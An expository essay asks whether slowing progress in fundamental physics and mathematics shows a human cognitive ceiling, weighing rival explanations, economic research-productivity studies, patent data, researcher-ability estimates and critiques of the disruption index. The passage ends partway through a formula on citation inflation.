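# Is the slowdown in fundamental physics and mathematics evidence of a human cognitive ceiling?

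## What would count as evidence of a cognitive ceiling

Fundamental physics looks for the basic laws of matter, space and time. Its current theory of matter, the Standard Model, covers the known elementary particles and every known force except gravity. Physicists had worked out its outline by the mid-1970s, and the field has not had a change as large as quantum mechanics since. In mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, went unproved for more than 150 years despite repeated attempts. Economists find that a given amount of technical progress takes more researchers than it used to.

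Under the cognitive ceiling hypothesis, progress slows because people have already solved most of the problems that human minds can solve. There are several rival explanations, and most of them would produce much the same slowdown.

### Three kinds of slowdown

People who say that science has slowed may mean that total progress has fallen, that progress per researcher has fallen, or that the largest discoveries have become rarer. Any of these can easily happen without the others. The online notes *Scientific stagnation* give a simple example. World population grew from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to about 6 billion in 2000. Suppose the number of scientists grew only in proportion, and that scientists in 2000 were half as productive as those in 1900. Total output would still be more than 1.8 times as high in 2000, even though research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the effective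 number of researchers, had halved.

In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that the number of first-rate results grows only with the logarithm of effort, so going from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 would add no more first-rate work than going from 100 to 1,000. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested this on nineteenth-century physics and mathematics by comparing manpower with the number of first-rate contributors. In both disciplines the law held except in the early phases, when returns were better and closer to the square root of manpower. But the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms per unit of effort stayed constant or increased.

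That result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a cognitive ceiling from diminishing returns, because returns were already diminishing in the century before relativity and quantum mechanics. Wagner-Döbler also found that the ratio of returns to effort fluctuated a good deal, so a few flat decades might be a temporary low.

### What the hypothesis says

A cognitive ceiling could be a discovery ceiling, where people could not find the answer with any feasible effort, or a comprehension ceiling, where they could not understand the answer once it had been found. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, make nearly the same distinction, between having an accurate representation of some part of the world and having an intuitive grasp of it. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can derive how many faces, edges and vertices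 it has, but it is doubtful that any of them can picture one. The same is true of curved space-time, which physicists can describe accurately enough to make satellite navigation work.

"Understand" therefore needs a fairly modest meaning. A useful test is whether specialists can follow the argument, say why it works and apply it to a neighbouring problem. If understanding meant forming a mental picture, or finding the thing natural, then physics reached its comprehension ceiling long ago and kept advancing anyway. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014) recounts that Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, and that his successors stopped seeking an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories.

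Progress can be slow without having reached a cognitive ceiling. Boudry and colleagues contrast a wall, where inquiry stops, with a swamp, where each further step takes more effort but no particular step is the last. They think the swamp is much more likely. If ten times as many mathematicians would have settled a question within a generation, a shortage of labour is enough to explain the delay. The distinction is blurred, though, because a search that would occupy every living mathematician for a thousand years is out of reach in practice even if each step is easy.

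The evidence also depends on whose capacity is being tested. Nobody can model the climate in their head, and probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, though Boudry and colleagues argue that the scientific community does. The fair unit seems to be that community, together with its libraries, instruments and ordinary software. An AI system that finds the central idea on its own has to count separately, because otherwise every discovery would be human by definition and the ceiling hypothesis could never be true.

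### Where the idea comes from

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which are beyond them. He regards it as a biological truism that such mysteries exist. The genes that let people grow arms also prevent them from growing wings, and minds should have similar limits. Rats, for example, never learn to run a maze laid out by the prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept of a prime number.

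The philosopher Colin McGinn made the idea more exact in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), which calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if that mind cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. McGinn applied this to consciousness, but guessed that even the more arcane parts of cosmology and quantum theory might lie just inside human limits. He called a long record of failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive" evidence of closure.

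Chomsky's truism is hard to deny, but it implies only that human cognition has some limit and doesn't establish where that limit lies. If the limit is far above present research, Chomsky would still be right, but the slowdown would need another explanation.

Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, reaches a pessimistic conclusion about scientific progress from economic limits rather than cognitive ones. He treats research as exploration outward from everyday conditions towards extreme temperatures, pressures and energies. Each generation of instruments opens up a region, researchers make the main discoveries available there, and further progress has to wait for a more powerful and more expensive generation. This account is persuasive for experimental physics, but Wagner-Döbler found the same diminishing returns in mathematics. Mathematics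 does not depend on such instruments, so its diminishing returns must have another cause.

The journalist John Horgan brought these ideas to a wide readership in *The End of Science* (1996). His main claim was that science has succeeded so well that nothing left to discover will match evolution or relativity, which people can discover only once. In *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?*, he argues that the remaining questions, such as why there is something rather than nothing, give rise to "ironic science", speculation like superstring theory that may inspire wonder but cannot deliver the truth. In *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, he lists the limits as physical, economic, political and cognitive, so his thesis combines several explanations. It would fit a world with a great deal of undiscovered physics and no money for accelerators about as well as a world where the remaining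 physics is too hard for even the best physicists to understand.

In an essay republished by Confluence as *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, Martin Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, suggests that science could stop because some areas are finished, or because it reaches concepts that people can no more grasp than a monkey can grasp Darwinism. He says physicists might never understand the fundamental nature of space and time "because the mathematics is just too hard". Part of his reasoning is that human brains have barely changed since our ancestors lived on the savanna. Boudry and colleagues rebut this part well by pointing out that alien anthropologists visiting 40,000 years ago could have used the same reasoning to conclude that humans would never understand curved space-time.

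The physicist David Deutsch denies that any such bound exists. In Patel's interview with him, *David Deutsch*, he argues that a brain is a universal computer, meaning that with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can run. Its hardware limits therefore come down to speed and memory, and people can extend both with whatever technology a supposedly superior being uses. So humans could, in principle, reach any explanation that such a being could.

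Chomsky replies that an infinite range can still have limits, just as English has infinitely many sentences but none in Greek. This seems to miss what is distinctive in Deutsch's argument, since a universal computer can run a grammar of Greek as well as one of English. Rees has a better reply, which is that a few lines of code can generate the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate fractal, but running them doesn't give anyone insight into its shape. Being able to run a program that someone supplies also doesn't mean being able to find it. Deutsch accepts that some computations would outlast the universe. If his argument works, it rules out answers that people could never reach with any aid. But people with their current brains and tools might still be unable to find certain answers in any feasible time, which is all that a discovery ceiling requires.

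### The rival explanations

Deutsch blames the slowdown on the sociology of academic life, and dates a "solidification" of theoretical physics to the 1920s. This is one form of the incentives explanation, which holds that researchers could do better work but get jobs, grants and reputation for something else.

The depletion explanation is that easier discoveries come first, whoever is looking. It is the explanation most similar to a ceiling, because a field that keeps using up its easier problems will eventually reach any ceiling that exists. But under depletion, unlike at a ceiling, extra effort still produces results, though they take increasing effort. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*, a column by Horgan, says that the low-hanging fruit is gone and that the hard question is when to conclude that some of the rest is unreachable. The missing-experiments explanation, by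 contrast, is that theorists are able enough but have nothing to test their ideas against.

The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a researcher must learn before they can add anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones, whose work *Scientific stagnation* excerpts at length, estimated that great innovators typically became active in research at age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at 31 by the end. In physics, however, the share of Nobel winners who did their prize-winning work by the age of 30 rose to a peak of 31% in 1923, as quantum mechanics was taking shape, and then declined. Physicists of that period mostly cited recent papers. Quantum mechanics apparently made much of the older learning unnecessary, which suggests that the burden can also fall.

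A composition effect is a fall in researchers' average ability caused by growth of the profession. If a field once employed its best 1,000 candidates and now employs 10,000, output per head drops even though the original 1,000 are as good as ever. This would explain falling research productivity but not a shortage of great discoveries, since the people most likely to make them are still at work.

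Finally, the measures may be wrong. Horgan complains in the same column that economists give too little credit to digital technology and to discoveries like the big bang, which add to understanding but not to national income.

These explanations part company on four questions.

| Explanation | Does a field that needs no experiments slow down? | Do more researchers help? | Do abler minds help without new data? | Can people follow the answer afterwards? |
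|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery ceiling | Yes | Hardly | Yes, a great deal | Often |
| Comprehension ceiling | Yes, once new work must build on answers nobody understands | Hardly | Yes, but people cannot build on the results | No |
| Depletion | Yes | Yes, at a rising cost per result | Yes | Yes |
| Missing experiments | No | Only if they can produce new measurements | Little | Yes |
| Burden of knowledge | Yes | Yes, where they can divide the work | Yes, especially fast learners | Yes, after long study |
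| Incentives | Yes, if its rewards are distorted too | Little, under the same rewards | Some; better rewards would help more | Yes |
| Composition effect | Yes, if the profession has grown | Yes, by less per person | Yes; the level of the existing best is enough | Yes |
| Measurement error | Only on the faulty measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The column on abler minds does little to separate the explanations, because greater ability would help under nearly all of them. A very capable solver's success where people had failed does not establish a ceiling without evidence that more people, working for longer, would have failed too. Each case requires identifying the binding constraint, which is whichever of ability, labour and data would speed progress most if it were increased while the others stayed fixed.

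### How much a slowdown proves

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 research fields have reached a cognitive ceiling and 18 of those 20 slow down. Suppose also that other causes, such as depletion and longer training, slow 72 of the remaining 80. Then 18 of the 90 slowed fields have reached a ceiling, which is 20%, the same share as among all 100 fields. Learning that a field has slowed doesn't make a ceiling more likely in this case, because 90% of fields slow down with or without one. If the other causes slowed only 48 of the 80, the share would rise to 18 in 66, or about 27%, which is still low.

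In a rarer pattern, a field adds staff for decades to no effect, no new measurements arrive, and then an abler solver settles the question quickly. If this happened in 10 of the 20 fields with a ceiling and in 4 of the other 80, then 10 of the 14 fields showing the pattern, about 71%, would have a ceiling. The nineteenth-century record suggests that diminishing returns are normal in a mature discipline, so the slowdown itself is probably weak evidence. Better evidence has to come from particular problems and what finally solved them.

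### Data, and what a proof checker adds

Until recently, nobody could test the effect of adding ability while holding other factors fixed, because there was no other kind of mind to add. AI systems make an imperfect version of that test possible. They also add labour, since one system can run as thousands of copies, and they reduce the burden of knowledge, since they have absorbed far more of the literature than any person could read. Rees, in *What are the limits of human understanding*, imagines a machine that finds a room-temperature superconductor by calculating the properties of millions of candidate materials. Such a discovery would be worthy of a Nobel prize, but it would result mostly from added labour rather than greater ability.

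"Data" can mean experimental data or training data. Experimental data are measurements of nature, such as the tracks that particles leave in a detector. Physicists need more of them to choose between theories that agree on every result so far. Training data are the examples an AI system learns from, such as text, computer code and worked solutions. Theoretical physics has an enormous literature for an AI system to learn from, but that literature cannot replace measurements that nobody has made. Pure mathematics needs no measurements, but an AI system may still lack enough detailed, correct proofs to learn from. A shortage of training data limits the AI system and has no bearing on whether human mathematicians have reached a ceiling.

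Lean is a programming language and proof checker. The author, human or machine, writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems already proved. Ordinary published proofs skip steps that experts can fill in, and referees sometimes miss a gap. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, which makes writing for it laborious. It is relevant to a cognitive ceiling mainly because it separates checking a proof from understanding it. Before such checkers existed, mathematicians accepted a proof largely because other mathematicians had followed it. Now a proof can pass the check before anyone has understood it, so a comprehension ceiling could appear as a theorem that everyone accepts and nobody can explain. A person still has to make sure that the code states the theorem mathematicians had in mind, because Lean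 checks only that the proof fits the theorem as coded.

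## Research productivity in industry and the economy

Much of the case that research productivity has fallen rests on one paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the growth of several technologies with the research that went into them. In almost every case they examined, growth had held roughly steady or slowed while research effort multiplied. The detailed figures here come from their 2017 working paper of the same title.

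They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Economists cannot observe research productivity directly, so they infer it by dividing growth by research effort. If growth slows because of regulation, or because customers ignore a good invention, the calculation still shows a fall in research productivity.

### Counting ideas and researchers

Ideas have no natural unit. Bloom and colleagues define them so that a constant flow of ideas produces a constant percentage growth rate. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip from one thousand to two thousand therefore counts as much as doubling it from one billion to two billion. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

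"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of men with a university degree. If an industry spends $10 million on R&D and these graduates earn an average of $100,000, it has 100 effective researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment. Dividing by earnings prevents rising salaries from looking like rising effort. It is also meant to adjust for talent, since hiring less able people at lower pay increases spending by less than it increases the headcount.

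### What they found

Computer chips are the paper's clearest case. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Over the same 43 years, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher must have contributed one eighteenth as much growth at the end as at the start. The annual fall is ln(18)/43, or about 6.7%, close to the 6.8% the paper reports. At that rate, research productivity halves about every ten years.

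The factor of 18 depends on which R&D spending is counted. It drops to 8 if each firm's R&D counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and rises to 26 on a broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects Intel's growth.

Part of the difficulty was physical. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* describes how designers ran out of space once components had shrunk to tens of nanometres, until a design introduced in 2011 got round this by standing the transistors on their sides. The most advanced factories now cost more than $10 billion each. Each doubling can take more effort because matter is harder to work with at that scale, even if engineers are nowhere near the limits of what they can understand.

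For crops, the measure of output is growth in average yields on American farms, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by around 1.5% a year. Between 1969 and 2009, research on corn seed rose 23-fold and its productivity fell 52-fold. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, productivity falls 12-fold for corn and rises slightly for cotton, the only increase among the paper's main results.

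The pattern in medicine is less consistent. Drug companies' research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Because drugs differ greatly in value, Bloom and colleagues also looked at deaths from cancer and heart disease. They lacked spending figures for each disease, so they measured research effort by the number of publications or published clinical trials. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. However, this ratio had risen substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can apparently become easier to find before they become harder to find.

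Research productivity has fallen across the American economy as a whole. It could have held steady even while falling in every industry, if new technologies kept replacing those that ran into diminishing returns, as electric power followed steam. Bloom and colleagues tested this using total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Since the 1930s, the effective number of American researchers has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Growth itself fell by less than a factor of two, and the increase in researchers accounts for the rest of the decline in research productivity.

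They found the same pattern inside companies. Using sales growth as the output, they measured research productivity in 469 listed firms that they could follow for three decades. It fell 9-fold on average, though it rose in about 12% of the firms. A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the research blog Nintil, applied the method outside the United States and also found a decline.

| Output | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
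|---|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Soybean yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Wheat yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cotton yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
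| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Years of life saved, cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Years of life saved, heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |

### The idea production function

The last column of the table comes from an equation that economists call the idea production function:

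growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the productivity of the whole economy. S is the effective number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much growth increases when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is less than 1, growth less than doubles, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how past progress affects the difficulty of the next 1% increase in A. If β is 0, past progress has no effect. The larger β is, the faster the next 1% gets harder as A rises.

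For growth to stay constant, the rise in S^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β), so λ times the growth rate of S must equal β times the growth rate of A. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes β the annual rate of decline in research productivity divided by the growth rate of A. For chips, β is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, it is about 5% divided by about 1.5%, or 3.4.

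Although chips are the paper's most famous example of declining research productivity, they have the mildest diminishing returns in the table. Each time the number of transistors doubles, keeping up the pace takes about 15% more researchers (a factor of 2^0.2), compared with more than ten times as many (2^3.4) each time productivity in the whole economy doubles. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the number of transistors doubled so often. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make the extra research worth paying for.

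These results also depend heavily on defining an idea as a percentage gain. Multiplying the equation by A gives the absolute gain, which with λ at 1 is α · A^(1−β) per researcher. This rises over time if β is below 1, as it did for chips. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million, so a researcher in 2014 added roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip as one in 1971. For the economy as a whole, β is well above 1, so even the absolute gain per researcher fell.

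This equation has no ceiling, because enough extra researchers can keep growth going however large β is. That makes it a mathematical version of depletion. At a discovery ceiling, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing, so either λ would be close to zero or β would rise sharply as A approached some maximum. Chips kept up their 35% growth for more than four decades with no sign of a maximum.

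Steady growth lets us estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so it doesn't establish that the 18-fold increase in researchers kept chips improving, or that labour was the binding constraint. The data would look the same if λ were 1 and β were 0.2, in which case the work got harder and the new researchers made up for it. They would also look the same if both were almost zero in the same ratio, in which case the staff of 1971 could have kept up the pace alone and the researchers added since then contributed almost nothing. The second case is hard to believe because the industry went on paying for the research, but the figures don't rule it out.

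Bloom and colleagues give several reasons for setting λ to 1. Their measure of effort already adjusts for less talented recruits, duplication should matter less when a field expands gradually, and economists have not agreed on a better value. They also point out that a lower λ would shrink the decline in research productivity without reversing it. This defence is good enough for their purpose of testing growth models that assume constant research productivity. It isn't enough for the ceiling hypothesis, because a ceiling and depletion differ mainly in whether more researchers help.

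### Patents per dollar of research

An article in the magazine Asterisk gives an example of how the identity can mislead. If plant breeders keep producing better seeds but farmers don't buy them, perhaps because new seeds are risky, yields stagnate. The calculation then shows a fall in research productivity even though the breeders are as inventive as ever.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues tried to study how research leads to ideas separately from how ideas lead to growth. They used patents to count ideas, and matched American patents to confidential Census Bureau records on nearly all private US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. In their data, as in Bloom's, growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat while R&D spending roughly tripled.

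Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose by about half. They fell among publicly listed firms, which may explain why earlier researchers, who often relied on data from those firms, found a decline. Listed firms and manufacturers both account for a shrinking share of patents. Manufacturers' share of the most original patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s.

Fort and colleagues then compared each firm with itself over time, tracking how its patenting changed with its research spending. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in R&D was associated with about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.6% more. This bears on λ in a way that Bloom's calculation could not, because it is evidence that additional research still produces something, and more than it used to. But the result is only a correlation, and it applies to individual firms. If one firm gains at the expense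 of a rival working on the same invention, the return to society is smaller. Firms may also spend more on R&D just when they have something promising to patent. Fort and colleagues reply that this bias would have to grow over time to produce the rising trend, and that a growing supply of promising projects would count against the idea that such projects are running out.

They also checked whether firms were producing fewer patents than their research spending would predict. Only two of the 18 versions of this test showed a clear long-term decline. But one of those two used the most obvious measures, ordinary patents and ordinary R&D spending, so the result is less one-sided than the count suggests.

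Growth in a firm's patents became a stronger predictor of growth in its sales per worker. In 1977–82, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. But the part of growth that firms have in common, which their own patents do not predict, rose until the early 1990s and then declined. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because the largest companies are better at keeping competitors out, but they did not test this.

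The obvious objection to using patents to count ideas is that firms keep some inventions secret, and that a patent can cover anything from a new kind of engine to a trivial change in packaging. Fort and colleagues acknowledge both problems. To allow for differences in quality, they repeated the analysis with citations from other firms' patents, and with "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Both measures rose relative to R&D over the whole period, though breakthrough patents surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell sharply and only partly recovered.

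These checks help, but probably less than they appear to. The breakthrough measure removes the average for each year, so if all patents became less original together, it would miss much of the decline. Citations have a similar weakness, because there are now more patents to cite earlier ones. The steady link between patents and sales is better evidence that patents have not become worthless, but sales depend on what customers will pay for, and a firm can profit from a patent that blocks a competitor. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have turned to "defensive" research that protects their position and adds little to growth.

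In an earlier draft from 2025, Fort and colleagues found that the stock market value of the average patent had declined, according to Asterisk. The magazine concludes that markets have got worse at rewarding good ideas. But investors would also pay less if the ideas were less useful, and share prices alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The two papers conflict less than their titles do. If every patent adds a fixed amount to technology and each researcher produces a constant number of patents, each researcher's contribution to percentage growth still falls, because the same amount is a smaller share of a larger total. Fort and colleagues accept that a growing flow of patents doesn't guarantee a rising growth rate. So individual ideas may be as easy to find as ever while exponential growth gets harder to sustain, which is roughly what Bloom and colleagues meant.

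The likely binding constraint on growth depends on which side is right. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a large supply of AI researchers is exactly what is needed for growth. If the obstacle is putting inventions to use, adding inventors, whether human or AI, will help less.

### A less selective profession

Both papers leave open whether the researchers themselves have changed. The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, which they have revised for the *American Economic Review*, that the average ability of American researchers halved between 1960 and 2021. The decline reflects a change in who becomes a researcher, as the share of the workforce employed in research has roughly tripled since the 1960s.

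Expanding the research workforce doesn't necessarily lower researchers' average ability. The effect depends on how people choose between jobs, which Ekerdt and Wu (2024) model in an earlier draft. Each person in the model has a general ability that makes a degree worthwhile, an ability specific to research and an ability specific to other graduate jobs. People decide whether to go to university, and then whether to become researchers, according to which choice offers them more in pay and satisfaction. When research expands, the people who join are those who had been close to indifferent between research and other work. Average ability falls if these recruits are less able than the typical researcher.

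Nobody has a direct measure of research ability going back to 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings, using surveys that follow the same graduates over several years. People who left research for other work earned less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average. Earnings among researchers also became more unequal after 1960, as one would expect if the profession had taken in a wider range of people.

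Most of the decline came from the expansion of universities. Researchers became a smaller share of graduates, and in the 2024 draft this slightly raised their average ability. But graduates had become a much less selective group, which lowered researchers' average ability by more.

Bloom's wage adjustment works if researchers become less able while other graduates do not, because researchers' pay then falls relative to the graduate wage. But if all graduates become less able, the wage used as a divisor falls too, and the adjustment overcounts effective researchers. Bloom and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated their calculations using national income per person instead of graduate earnings. The results were similar, so it is unclear how much of Ekerdt and Wu's halving is already included in Bloom's figures.

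Ekerdt and Wu conclude that, after adjusting for researchers' ability, research productivity fell half as much as earlier estimates suggested. Bloom's figures show an 8-fold fall for the whole economy between the 1960s and the 2000s. If those figures don't already adjust for any of the change in ability, the halving would explain a factor of 2 and leave a factor of 4 unexplained. The effect of changing ability should also fade once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce, while a high β, which makes ideas harder to find as technology advances, is permanent. In their 2024 draft, separating the two effects made predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high.

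The supplement to the latest version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026), adds two pieces of evidence that do not rely on earnings. Ekerdt and Wu compared scores on a US military aptitude test for two groups of Americans, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Scores were lower and more spread out in the later group among those who became scientists or engineers, but hardly changed among everyone else. They also compared inventors by the decade of their first patent. Those who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. They caution that this could partly reflect the burden of knowledge, because if learning a field takes longer, recent inventors will have produced less in their early years.

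If this estimate is right, then for a population of fixed size, three times as many researchers with half the average ability supply only 1.5 times as much research ability in total. The original researchers still supply 1 unit, and the newcomers, who are twice as numerous, supply 0.5, so the average newcomer is a quarter as productive as the average original researcher. Hiring more people would therefore be a poor substitute for high ability, which is scarce.

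This does not imply a cognitive ceiling, because total ability has still gone up. The model also assumes that more ability always produces more ideas, so it cannot be used to detect a ceiling.

### Physics and mathematics

Bloom and colleagues did not sample fundamental physics or pure mathematics. Neither did Fort and colleagues, because theorems and laws of nature cannot be patented. Ekerdt and Wu count scientists and engineers who do R&D in any field, and so few of them are theoretical physicists that almost any change in that group would leave the average unaffected.

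Applying these numbers to physics would be a mistake. Estimates of β range from 0.2 for chips to 7.2 for corn, and the estimate for cotton is negative on the broader measure of research, so there is no typical value to use. It is also unclear what A would be in physics. The discovery of the Higgs boson did not raise knowledge of particles by some percentage, and the equation cannot represent a change like quantum mechanics, which replaced the theory that physicists had been improving.

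Research productivity fell several-fold in plant breeding, drug development and chip design, even though people kept making progress and nobody suspects that the next step in those fields is beyond human understanding. A fall of the same size in theoretical physics would therefore not be surprising.

The commercial obstacles that Fort and colleagues suspect cannot explain a slowdown in mathematics, because a proof counts as progress even if nobody sells it. The composition effect could apply to both physics and mathematics if they expanded faster than the supply of very able people. But it could explain a shortage of great discoveries only if the most able people had gone into other work, and estimates for the whole research workforce cannot show whether they did.

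## The measured decline of disruptive papers

Economists can measure research productivity by dividing outputs such as crop yields or transistor counts by research effort. Physics and mathematics have no such unit of output, so measuring their progress requires a substitute. Citations are the obvious one, because nearly every paper lists its references and databases hold those lists going back decades. The disruption index, or CD index (for "consolidation–disruption"), uses citations to estimate whether a paper replaced the work before it or added to it. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the index in 2017, and in 2023 it became the basis of a widely reported claim that science is losing its capacity for breakthroughs.

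### How the index works

To score a paper, researchers collect the later papers, usually from the next five years, that cite either the paper itself or anything in its reference list. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The score is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If F is 12, B is 30 and R is 18, the score is (12 − 30)/60, or −0.3. Of the 42 later papers that cited this one, 30 also cited its sources, which suggests that it added to earlier work without replacing it. If none of the 42 had cited the sources, the score would have been 42/60, or 0.7. A paper gets the maximum score of 1 if it has citations and no later paper cites its sources.

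Papers in the R group appear only in the denominator, so they pull a score towards zero without changing its sign. If R were 558 instead of 18, the same 42 papers would give a score of −18/600, or −0.03.

An important paper can have a low score. Two papers that reported Nobel-winning work, for example, score very differently. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because biologists stopped needing the rival models. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which gave physicists and chemists a practical way to calculate the behaviour of electrons in matter, scores −0.22, because it made the theorems behind it more useful.

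### The 2023 finding

In *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) calculated five-year scores for 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010 and listed in the commercial database Web of Science. They also scored 3.5 million American patents and repeated the main analysis on four other collections containing a further 20 million papers. *Nature* published a revised version in 2023, which increased the number of patents to 3.9 million.

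The average score fell in every broad field. It dropped from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences, the largest proportional fall of any field. However, "physical sciences" includes chemistry, geology and mathematics as well as physics, and fundamental physics is a small part of the category.

The decline was steepest in the early decades, and after about 1980 it was fairly modest in the physical sciences. This timing makes it hard to use the index to explain a stall in particle physics, because the scores fell fastest while physicists were still assembling the Standard Model.

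Park and colleagues looked for the same trend in scientists' vocabulary. They reasoned that new ideas need new words, so they measured the number of different words in paper titles as a share of all the words in them. From 1945 to 2010, this share fell by between 76.5% and 88%, depending on the field. The common verbs in titles also changed, from words like "produce", "form" and "determine" to words like "improve", "enhance" and "use".

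The evidence from verbs is suggestive, but fashions in titles also change for other reasons. The vocabulary measure has a more basic problem because the share of different words falls as any body of text grows. A second thousand titles will mostly repeat words from the first thousand, even if the research is just as original. Since the number of papers rose enormously, some of this decline was probably inevitable.

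The same analysis also found that the number of papers with very high scores stayed nearly constant, a more encouraging result that got less attention. The average fell because the number of other papers grew.

### Papers with no recorded references

If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can count as citing them. B and R are then both zero, so the formula reduces to F/F, and a paper with even one citation gets the maximum score of 1. This happens whether the paper cited nothing or the database is missing its references.

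Missing references alone can therefore produce a decline. Suppose 1,000 papers from 1950 would all score 0 if the records were complete, but the database has lost the references of 300 of them. If each of those 300 has at least one citation, it scores 1, and the average for 1950 is 0.3. If only 10 in every 1,000 papers from 2010 are missing their references, the average falls to 0.01, even though the research is no less disruptive.

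Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that errors in the data account for most of the measured decline. They found that a bug in plotting software had dropped 972,161 papers with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 from the original histogram, though the papers were still in the calculations. When they removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. The decline for patents shrank substantially.

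Holst and colleagues found that 97% of the papers with a disruption score of 1 in SciSciNet, an open database, had no recorded references. They looked up the originals of 100 of these papers, chosen at random, and 93 did contain references.

The 972,161 papers are only about 4.3% of the Web of Science sample, but each has a large effect on the average score. Together they contribute about 0.043 to the overall average, which Park and colleagues later put at 0.040. On those figures, the other papers average roughly zero. The effect is even stronger in SciSciNet. When Holst and colleagues added to their statistical model whether each paper had recorded references, the share of the variation in scores it explained rose from 15% to 95%, so the index in that database mostly reflects whether a paper has a recorded reference list.

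However, removing every paper with a score of 1 would also remove any that deserved the score. Some important papers really do cite nothing. Park and colleagues give the example of the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on what physicists now call quantum entanglement.

The finding also matters for physics in particular because one of the four additional collections consists of papers from the American Physical Society's journals. That collection showed the same decline, which also nearly vanished once Holst and colleagues removed the papers with a score of 1. The collection records only citations between the society's journals, so a paper from the 1940s that cited only European journals would seem to have no references.

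### Longer reference lists

Complete records would not remove every bias. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that papers now cite far more than they used to. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Each additional reference is another work that strangers might cite, so R grows. They rewrite the formula to separate this effect:

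CD = [(F − B) / (F + B)] × 1 / [1 + R/(F + B)]

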